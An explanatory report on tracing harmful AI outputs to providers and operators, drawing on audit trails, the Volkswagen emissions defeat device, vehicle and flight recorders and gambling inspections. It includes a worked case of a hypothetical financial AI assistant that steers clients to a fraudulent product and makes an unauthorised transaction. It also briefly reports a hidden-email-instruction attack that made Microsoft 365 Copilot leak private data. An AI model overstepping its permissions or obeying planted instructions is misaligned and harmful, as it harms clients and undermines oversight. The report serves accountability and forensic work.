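Trading records work well partly because only a limited group can send orders directly to an exchange. FINRA oversees about 3,200 brokers, and each must register and report under a known identifier. By contrast, a business can rent a language model with little more than an account and a payment card, or download an open model and run it without telling anyone.

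Orders also pass through trading venues, such as exchanges, that can reject a message without a valid member ID. AI outputs don't all pass through a central point before they reach the public, so dosage advice with no identifier can still spread as a screenshot.

A trading order consists mostly of standard fields, such as the share, price, quantity and time, so computers can match records from different firms. Prompts and answers are harder to match because they are free text, which people can reword, translate or copy in part. A central database of them would also create a much bigger privacy problem than the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) did.

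It would be more practical to leave the full logs with the companies and standardise a few fields. Each log entry could include a registered operator ID, a model version and a shared identifier like the CAT's routed order ID. A regulator could then trace an output without collecting everyone's conversations, provided it had first found at least one of the companies.

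## Comparisons with vehicles, aircraft and gambling machines

Regulators outside finance have also had to show what a machine did and who was responsible. Emissions regulators test cars from the outside, much as an investigator queries a model. Crash investigators rely on logs, and gambling inspectors check which version of its program a machine is running.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

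To approve a car, US regulators run it on rollers in a laboratory while it follows a published speed profile. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads in spring 2013, using portable equipment. They drove five routes in California and compared the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions with the US limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

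| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route (about 10 times) |

The report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today (2015), the news service of the researchers' university, identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Neither car had reported a fault. Both started the road tests with warm engines, which normally reduces emissions.

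Car B's emissions averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but stayed below it on flat stretches in cruise control. A tester who had driven only on those stretches would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an investigator who tries only a few prompts on an AI service could miss a problem that other prompts would reveal.

The road tests showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Car C also exceeded the limit on hills, so a large gap between road and laboratory results wasn't proof of cheating. When regulators asked Volkswagen for an explanation, its employees spent more than 18 months blaming innocent technical problems (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The company admitted in early September 2015 that it had used cheating software (CARB, *Air Resources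 Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). About 590,000 US vehicles had the software (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

### What the engine software revealed

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, later examined the software itself. They found that it recognised a test in three steps:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within set ranges.
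2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance covered and the time taken with stored curves, several of which closely matched official tests.
3. Once the journey had departed from every stored curve, the software switched to normal driving mode and weakened the emission controls.

The researchers analysed 924 versions of the software and found a potential cheating function in 406, of which 333 had at least one active test curve. Some versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The Justice Department says Volkswagen employees described the update as a way to improve durability and emissions. The timing and the false explanation are much better evidence of intent than the road measurements.

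The software also showed how Bosch and the carmakers had divided the work. Bosch developed the engine control code, and carmakers adjusted its settings for each vehicle. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the test-detection function and Volkswagen enabled it, and no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code. Some of their documents came from car-tuning sites, so they couldn't be sure those were authentic. An AI provider and an operator divide control in much the same way when the provider trains the model and the operator writes its instructions.

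Software can't show which managers knew about the cheating, so US prosecutors relied on evidence of internal meetings. They allege that at one meeting a head of engine development authorised the project knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only by cheating. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to several crimes, including obstructing justice by destroying documents.

In Germany, a court convicted four former managers in 2025, but appeals are pending. Another trial opened on 24 November 2026, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026). More than 13 years after the road tests, courts are still deciding who was responsible.

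The road tests were cheap: Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's award at about $69,387. The tests worked because the researchers could drive the cars as ordinary customers would, and the software could not detect that it was being tested.

An investigator can copy this approach by querying an AI service from ordinary accounts with unpublished prompts. But a car owner keeps the car and its software, so Contag and colleagues could collect software versions spanning eight years. Customers of a hosted model have no copy, so once the provider replaces a version, only the provider can supply the old one. Road tests show how a type of car behaves but can't identify which car produced a particular cloud of exhaust. Similarly, when several operators use one model, querying it can't identify which operator's system produced a particular output.

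### What cars record

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US road safety regulator, set common standards for storing and retrieving this data. The US rules cover only recorders that manufacturers choose to install, whereas the EU requires recorders in new cars. Cars that can drive themselves in some conditions may also need a separate log of whether the driver or the system was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, sets out what this log must contain.

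| System | What it records | How much it keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags and similar readings | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | The owner; others with consent, a court order or another legal exception |
| EU event data recorder | Similar readings, without details that identify the car or owner | 5 seconds before a crash | National authorities, for accident research and analysis |
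| Automated driving log (UN Regulation 157) | When the system took or gave up control, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and faults, with the time and software version | Recommended capacity of 2,500 entries, or about six months' use | Depends on national law |

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the US recording period from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings per second to ten, which gives 200 readings of each measurement instead of 10. After manufacturers objected to the timetable, NHTSA (2026) agreed to phase in the change from September 2028. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, it will cover all of most manufacturers' new vehicles with recorders by September 2031.

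The automated driving log is more useful for attribution than an ordinary US recorder because it shows whether the human or the software was driving, which the US recorder doesn't have to include. Germany requires records of who was in control to be kept for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident, and lets an injured person obtain them if needed for a claim.

### The missing Tesla data

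A 2019 crash in Florida showed why it matters who holds a vehicle's data. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for the car's data from the moments before the collision, but Tesla said it didn't have that data.

Electrek (2025), citing trial transcripts, reports that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash. At the time, Autopilot computers normally uploaded crash data and then marked the car's copy for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a copy of the computer's memory. The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla later told the court the data had been on its servers all along.

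Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In August 2025, a jury found the company partly liable and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

The recovered data gave the plaintiffs direct evidence of how Autopilot had performed, so they no longer had to rely on Tesla's account. It's less clear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and didn't adequately check that they were paying attention. Two experts interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) also emphasised these faults, along with Tesla's marketing, and neither suggested that the alleged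 deletion explained the size of the award.

The plaintiffs could check Tesla's statements because they had the car's computer. A patient with a screenshot of dangerous dosage advice has no such device to examine, because the model runs on someone else's machines. If the provider says it can't find the log, the only other copy may be the operator's.

AI companies could still copy the short, standard format of the automated driving log. A record of the model version, the operator and any change to the instructions would take up little space. Companies could keep this record after deleting the full conversation, so a patient's questions would not be exposed.

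### Flight recorders and independent investigators

Aviation has a stronger system because airlines can't choose whether to fit recorders, and an independent body reads them after an accident. Large airliners carry two:

- **The flight data recorder** stores at least the last 25 hours of readings, such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls.
- **The cockpit voice recorder** stores the crew's voices and other cockpit sounds. Many keep only the last two hours, though newer ones keep 25.

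An aircraft's flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder both have protective cases, typically built to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

After a serious accident, the airline must preserve the flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them and reads the data in its own laboratory. Airlines and manufacturers can provide technical experts, but the NTSB doesn't let their lawyers or insurers take part. Investigators can therefore use the companies' expertise while keeping control of the evidence.

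Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international agreement on civil aviation, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use many of the underlying facts. The law also generally prevents the board from releasing cockpit recordings, but the board can publish relevant parts of a transcript. These limits make people more willing to admit mistakes.

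The separation isn't complete, since police and prosecutors can run their own investigations. After a Germanwings airliner crashed in the French Alps in 2015, a French prosecutor announced within two days, based on the cockpit recording, that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately. The safety investigators' final report took about a year.

Recorders can also lose evidence or leave important questions unanswered. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. The aircraft landed safely, but the voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and it recorded over the incident because nobody switched it off in time.

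The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers had opened the panel at Boeing's factory the previous September, but Boeing couldn't find a record of the work. Security cameras might have shown who did it, but Boeing kept the footage for only 30 days. In March 2024, the NTSB still didn't know who had opened and closed the panel. In 2025 it attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. The NTSB could therefore identify the responsible company and its failures without knowing who had left out the bolts.

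This system is expensive. A pair of recorders costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the NTSB's budget, which also covers rail, road and sea accidents, was about $140 million in 2024. Aviation investigators can afford to be thorough because serious airline accidents are rare.

An aircraft recorder's twenty-five hours of data are usually enough because people know at once when an aircraft has crashed. Harm from an AI system may take weeks to discover, while the service keeps running and deleting old logs. An aircraft recorder also covers one aircraft with one operator, whereas a model provider's logs mix the requests of thousands of operators.

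Independent custody of records would be easier to copy. A law could require an AI company to preserve its logs after a serious incident and let an independent investigator search them. METR's researchers did something similar at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, but they needed the company's agreement and relied on transcripts that OpenAI selected. Engineers would probably be more candid if the safety investigation were separate from enforcement, though a regulator that wanted to fine the company might then have to gather some of its evidence itself.

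### How regulators check gambling machines

Gambling regulators try to identify a machine's software before anything goes wrong. In Nevada, the process works broadly like this:

1. A licensed manufacturer sends a new game to an independent laboratory, which tests its random-number generator, payout calculations and other functions.
2. The state's gambling regulators decide whether to approve it, often after a trial in a casino.
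3. The laboratory or regulator records a hash of the approved program.
4. Inspectors visit casinos, compute the hash of the program on a machine and compare it with the record.
5. The manufacturer needs approval for changes before casinos can install them.

A matching hash shows that the machine contains the approved program, just as a hash can identify a file of model weights. Locks, seals and maintenance records help show that nobody changed the program between the disputed game and the inspection. If a casino and a player can't settle a dispute over $500 or more, the casino must notify the Nevada Gaming Control Board immediately. The Board can then examine the machine, its record of recent games and any video of the player.

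The hash alone doesn't show whether the player won. In 2011, a machine at an Iowa casino displayed a bonus of about $41.8 million to a player whose winning spin was worth $1.85. The state regulator had a laboratory examine the machine. The manufacturer had warned casinos about false bonus messages a year earlier. In *McKee v Isle of Capri Casinos* (2015), the Iowa Supreme Court ruled for the casino because the rules of the game didn't include such a bonus.

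Nobody disputed which machine had displayed the message, so the outcome of the case depended on the rules of the game. An approved program can also contain a fault, which every copy with the same hash will share. A hash match can therefore rule out a secret change by the casino and suggest that the manufacturer made a mistake.

Inspectors also need tools they can trust. In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, an engineer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, altered its testing equipment so that inspectors unknowingly installed cheating software on the machines they checked. An AI regulator that uses a provider's software to verify model versions should test that software independently.

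Manufacturers generally pay for laboratory tests, and casinos have to wait for approved updates. This is tolerable for a slot machine, which may run the same program for years, but it would be much harder for hosted models because they change more often. A hash of the weights also wouldn't reveal a new system prompt.

Online gambling is a closer comparison because the games run on a company's servers. Britain's Gambling Commission requires approved laboratories to test new games and changes that could affect fairness. Companies can release minor updates after testing them internally, but must keep records for an annual audit. They must also monitor whether games pay out at the expected rate.

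AI regulators could adopt similar rules, requiring providers to register a hash of each new version and log smaller changes for later inspection. Deciding which changes are minor would be difficult, since a short instruction or a small fine-tuning dataset can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

A slot machine also has a serial number and stands in a known casino, so the inspector knows who operates it. But the models used by the pharmacy and the symptom checker would both match the same registered hash. A register of model versions would therefore need a separate record of which operator was using each version, and when.

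## A worked case from complaint to finding

Most investigations have to combine several kinds of evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The assistant runs on another company's model and can search a store of documents, read clients' past conversations and make transactions. It eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

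In the original case, the investigators already know which firm is involved. Suppose instead that they have to find it, and that the firm has fine-tuned the model through the provider's service. The numbers in this extended case are illustrative.

### From forty firms to eight

A regulator receives an anonymous complaint with a screenshot in which an AI assistant tells a client to move their savings into a fraudulent product. The screenshot shows the date but not the firm's name, and forty firms offer similar assistants. If each firm is equally likely to have sent the advice, the probability that Firm A sent it is 1 in 40, or odds of 1 to 39.

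The provider's detector then finds its watermark in the text. Eight of the forty firms, including Firm A, use that provider's model. If the detector never makes mistakes, a match is certain if Firm A sent the text. If another firm did, a match has a probability of 7 in 39, because seven of the other 39 firms use the model. The odds rule gives

1/39 × 39/7 = 1/7

which is a probability of 1 in 8. Further tests of the base model can't raise this figure, because they would give the same result for all eight firms.

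An imperfect detector would leave the probability that Firm A sent the text below 1 in 8. According to *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024), a plain statement that two things have the same source has a likelihood ratio of (1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate. If both rates are 5%, the ratio is 19, and the probability for Firm A is about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the eight firms' assistants give equal amounts of advice. If Firm A's assistant gives half of the total, the probability that Firm A sent this text is closer to 1 in 2.

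### What a log match adds

The provider searches its logs for a 60-token passage from the screenshot and finds it in an answer sent to Firm A's account on the right date. A passage that long is very unlikely to match by chance, but an engineer could still search the wrong records or misread an account number.

Forensic scientists face the same problem with DNA. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, give this formula for the strength of a reported match:

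likelihood ratio = 1 / (m + e(1 − m))

Here m is the probability of a coincidental match and e is the probability that an error produces a false one. The formula assumes that the true source always matches. If m is one in a billion, the illustrative results are:

| Probability of a false match through error | Likelihood ratio | Probability for Firm A, starting from 1 in 40 | Probability for Firm A, starting from 1 in 8 |
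|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | About 500 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| 1 in 100 | About 100 | 71.9% | 93.5% |

A longer passage would hardly change these figures, because it would reduce m but not e. Measuring e would be more useful. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken favour blind tests, in which laboratory staff don't know that they are being tested. The test answers that a regulator plants to check a provider's log search could serve the same purpose.

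Searching more firms' logs produces more false matches, as does searching large model collections. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) also describes this problem. At an error rate of 1 in 500, a search of 5,000 firms' logs would produce about ten false matches. The true source would be one of about eleven matches, so each match would have only about a 9% chance of being the true source.

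### Separating the possible causes

Suppose the error rate is 1 in 500, so the regulator is about 98.6% sure that Firm A's assistant sent the advice. The cause could still be the base model, Firm A's fine-tuning, its instructions, a corrupted document in its store, or the client's own prompt. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches possible causes to the records that can test them. For example, logs of prompts and retrieved documents help test the last two causes. Change logs can show whether a recent update introduced a fault.

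The regulator reconstructs the logged request and runs it 1,000 times on the version that was in service. It then repeats the test, changing one element each time. This extends the three-way comparison of base model, fine-tuned model and instructions.

| Set-up | Answers recommending the product, out of 1,000 (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Everything as logged | 300 |
| Base model instead of the fine-tuned one | 2 |
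| Firm A's instructions removed | 290 |
| Suspect document hidden | 280 |
| Client's prompt replaced with a neutral question about savings | 285 |
| Provider's default settings instead of the recorded ones | 295 |

Only the change of model makes a clear difference. Chance could easily produce gaps of 20 between sets of this size. Firm A's fine-tuning is therefore the main cause, and the regulator would next search the training data for examples that promote the product.

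*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method the regulator can use to test the document. It requires the logged prompt and query access to the model, but not the weights. The software hides one retrieved document at a time and reruns the prompt. If hiding a document weakens the bad answer, the software narrows the search to a sentence and then to a phrase. In one example, a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the method traces the mistake to a false sentence in one of three retrieved documents.

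It's important to hide the text in the logged prompt instead of editing the live document store. Cui and Liu warn that an edit can change which documents the system retrieves, so the bad answer might disappear even if the edited words didn't cause it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists several other methods for tracing a bad answer to part of a prompt or to a document.

In the original case, the firm finds that the suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. This doesn't rule out the document completely, because it might cause harm only in combination with the fine-tuning. Suppose hiding the document had reduced the number of bad answers from 300 to 10, while the base model gave 2 with or without it. Removing the fine-tuning would prevent 298 bad answers and hiding the document would prevent 290, for a total of 588, even though there were only 300 to prevent.

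Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this kind of double-counting by using the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding each cause before and after the other:

- **Fine-tuning:** (8 + 298) / 2 = 153
- **Document:** (0 + 290) / 2 = 145

The two shares add up to 298, the total increase over the base model without the document. They measure how much each cause contributed to the rate of bad advice, but don't show who was at fault.

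Shah developed the method to find which step in an AI agent's work caused a failure, so it is useful for investigating the unauthorised transaction. An agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. Asking another language model to read the record and identify the step that caused the failure is unreliable, and the best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%.

Suppose the assistant looked up the client's savings, chose the product, called the transaction tool and wrote a confirmation. The regulator reruns the process from each step, using a simulated tool so that no money moves. The assistant makes the purchase in 30% of runs restarted from the lookup or the choice, but in 98% of runs restarted from the tool call. The choice was the decisive step because it was the last step where restarting often prevented the purchase. The lookup seems equally important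 only because rerunning it makes the assistant choose again.

Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy in real investigations is uncertain. The method also doesn't explain why the firm's policy checks let the purchase through. In the original case the checks ran as configured, so an investigator would need to find out who configured them.

### The same case with less evidence

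| Evidence available | Probability that Firm A sent the advice (illustrative) | Strongest finding about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No logs or weights | 12.5% | None |
| Logs but no weights | 98.6% | The fault is probably in the model, but it could be in the base version or the fine-tuning |
| Weights but no logs | About 97% | Firm A's fine-tuning makes the model likely to recommend the product |

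Without logs or weights, the regulator can say only that the text probably came from the provider's model and that Firm A is one of eight possible sources. It could query all eight assistants, and it would have good evidence against Firm A if that firm's assistant were the only one still recommending the product. But in the original case the provider has already updated the model, so a harmless answer today would show very little.

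Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Outsiders couldn't tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed activity logs and the model's written reasoning.

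With logs but no weights, the regulator can identify the firm, the client's account and the time. If the provider still offers Firm A's fine-tuned version as a service, the regulator can also rerun the request several times, each time leaving out the instructions, the document or the client's wording. If the bad advice persists in every run, the fault is probably in the model. The regulator can't tell whether the fault comes from the base version or the fine-tuning unless it can query both versions.

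With access to the weights but no logs, the regulator calculates how probable the text is under each of the eight firms' versions of the model. If it is 200 times as probable under Firm A's version as under each of the others, the odds that Firm A's version produced it are 200 to 7, or a probability of about 97%. If all eight firms used the same unmodified weights, each firm's probability would stay at 1 in 8.

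Radvand and colleagues note that the designer of such a test can choose acceptable error rates in advance and set a minimum text length to meet them. A regulator with a single screenshot can't make the text longer, so it may have to accept a higher error rate. It also has to guess the prompt, and can't identify the client or tell whether a document contributed to this answer.

### How to write the finding

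The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives advice on reporting evidence to criminal courts in England and Wales. Much of it would work well in AI investigations, though it wasn't written for them. An expert should state the competing explanations, say how much more probable the evidence is under one than the other, and describe the method's limits. Whoever decides the case should judge how probable each explanation is, because that depends on all the evidence.

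In this case, a technical expert would report that a log match is about 500 times as probable if Firm A sent the advice as if another firm did. The regulator's decision-maker would combine that ratio with the starting odds of 1 to 7. On the guidance's verbal scale, a ratio in the hundreds means the observations are "much more probable" under the first explanation. When the supporting data are limited, the expert should give only the order of magnitude.

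The finding should treat each claim separately. This example uses the illustrative results from the full investigation:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence | What the regulator could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's assistant sent the advice | The passage appears in an answer to Firm A's account on the right date; likelihood ratio in the hundreds | High | Whether someone else was using Firm A's key |
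| Firm A's fine-tuning was the main cause | The fine-tuned model recommended the product in 300 of 1,000 runs and the base model in 2 | High | Who put the harmful examples in the training data |
| The suspect document had little effect | Hiding it reduced the count only from 300 to 280 | Medium | Whether the log included every retrieved document |
| Other clients received similar advice | Two similar complaints | Low | Other clients' conversations |

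Dehghantanha and Homayoun also grade claims separately. In their case's incident report, the provider's finding about poisoned data has high confidence, the firm's reconstruction has medium confidence, and the behaviour seen from outside has low confidence because the model has since changed. They also give the regulator's conclusion about the cause a low grade.

Basing these grades only on each party's access is too simple. A regulator with an authentic transcript can be very confident that the assistant gave the advice, even if it knows little about the cause. A provider with full access can still be wrong, particularly if it has an interest in blaming a customer's data. The grades also have no measured error rates because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun admit, nobody has tested the workflow on real investigations.

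The Forensic Science Regulator also asks experts to say how widely other experts' opinions might vary. The range might be narrow for a log match, but it would probably be broad for claims about why a model gave a particular answer.

### Common errors

Identifying the model does not identify its operator. The watermark in this case is good evidence about the provider, but it leaves eight firms as possible operators. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly warns against confusing where a trace came from, what someone did and whether they committed an offence. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the next.

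In July 2025, an update added outdated instructions to Grok on X, and the chatbot began posting offensive messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. An investigator who tested Grok after the repair would have been testing it with different instructions.

A failed search is weak evidence of innocence when the log is incomplete. If the provider kept only 60% of Firm A's conversations and found no match, the probability that Firm A sent the text would fall only from 12.5% to about 5%. The report should therefore say that the search found no match, without concluding that Firm A didn't send the text.

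*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) explains that reading a likelihood ratio as the odds amounts to assuming that both explanations were equally plausible at the start. In an example adapted from a real case, a zip pull found in a suspect's garden matched a murder victim's jacket. Cuellar estimated a likelihood ratio of 101, partly from a guess about how many other zip pulls existed. But the state had about five million matching zip pulls, so the odds that this one came from the jacket were about 1 in 5 million.

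If Firm A's log also contains the passage, multiplying 500 by 500 to report a ratio of 250,000 would be justified only if the two searches were independent. If both relied on the same wrongly transcribed passage or the same mistaken account number, the second match would add very little evidence.
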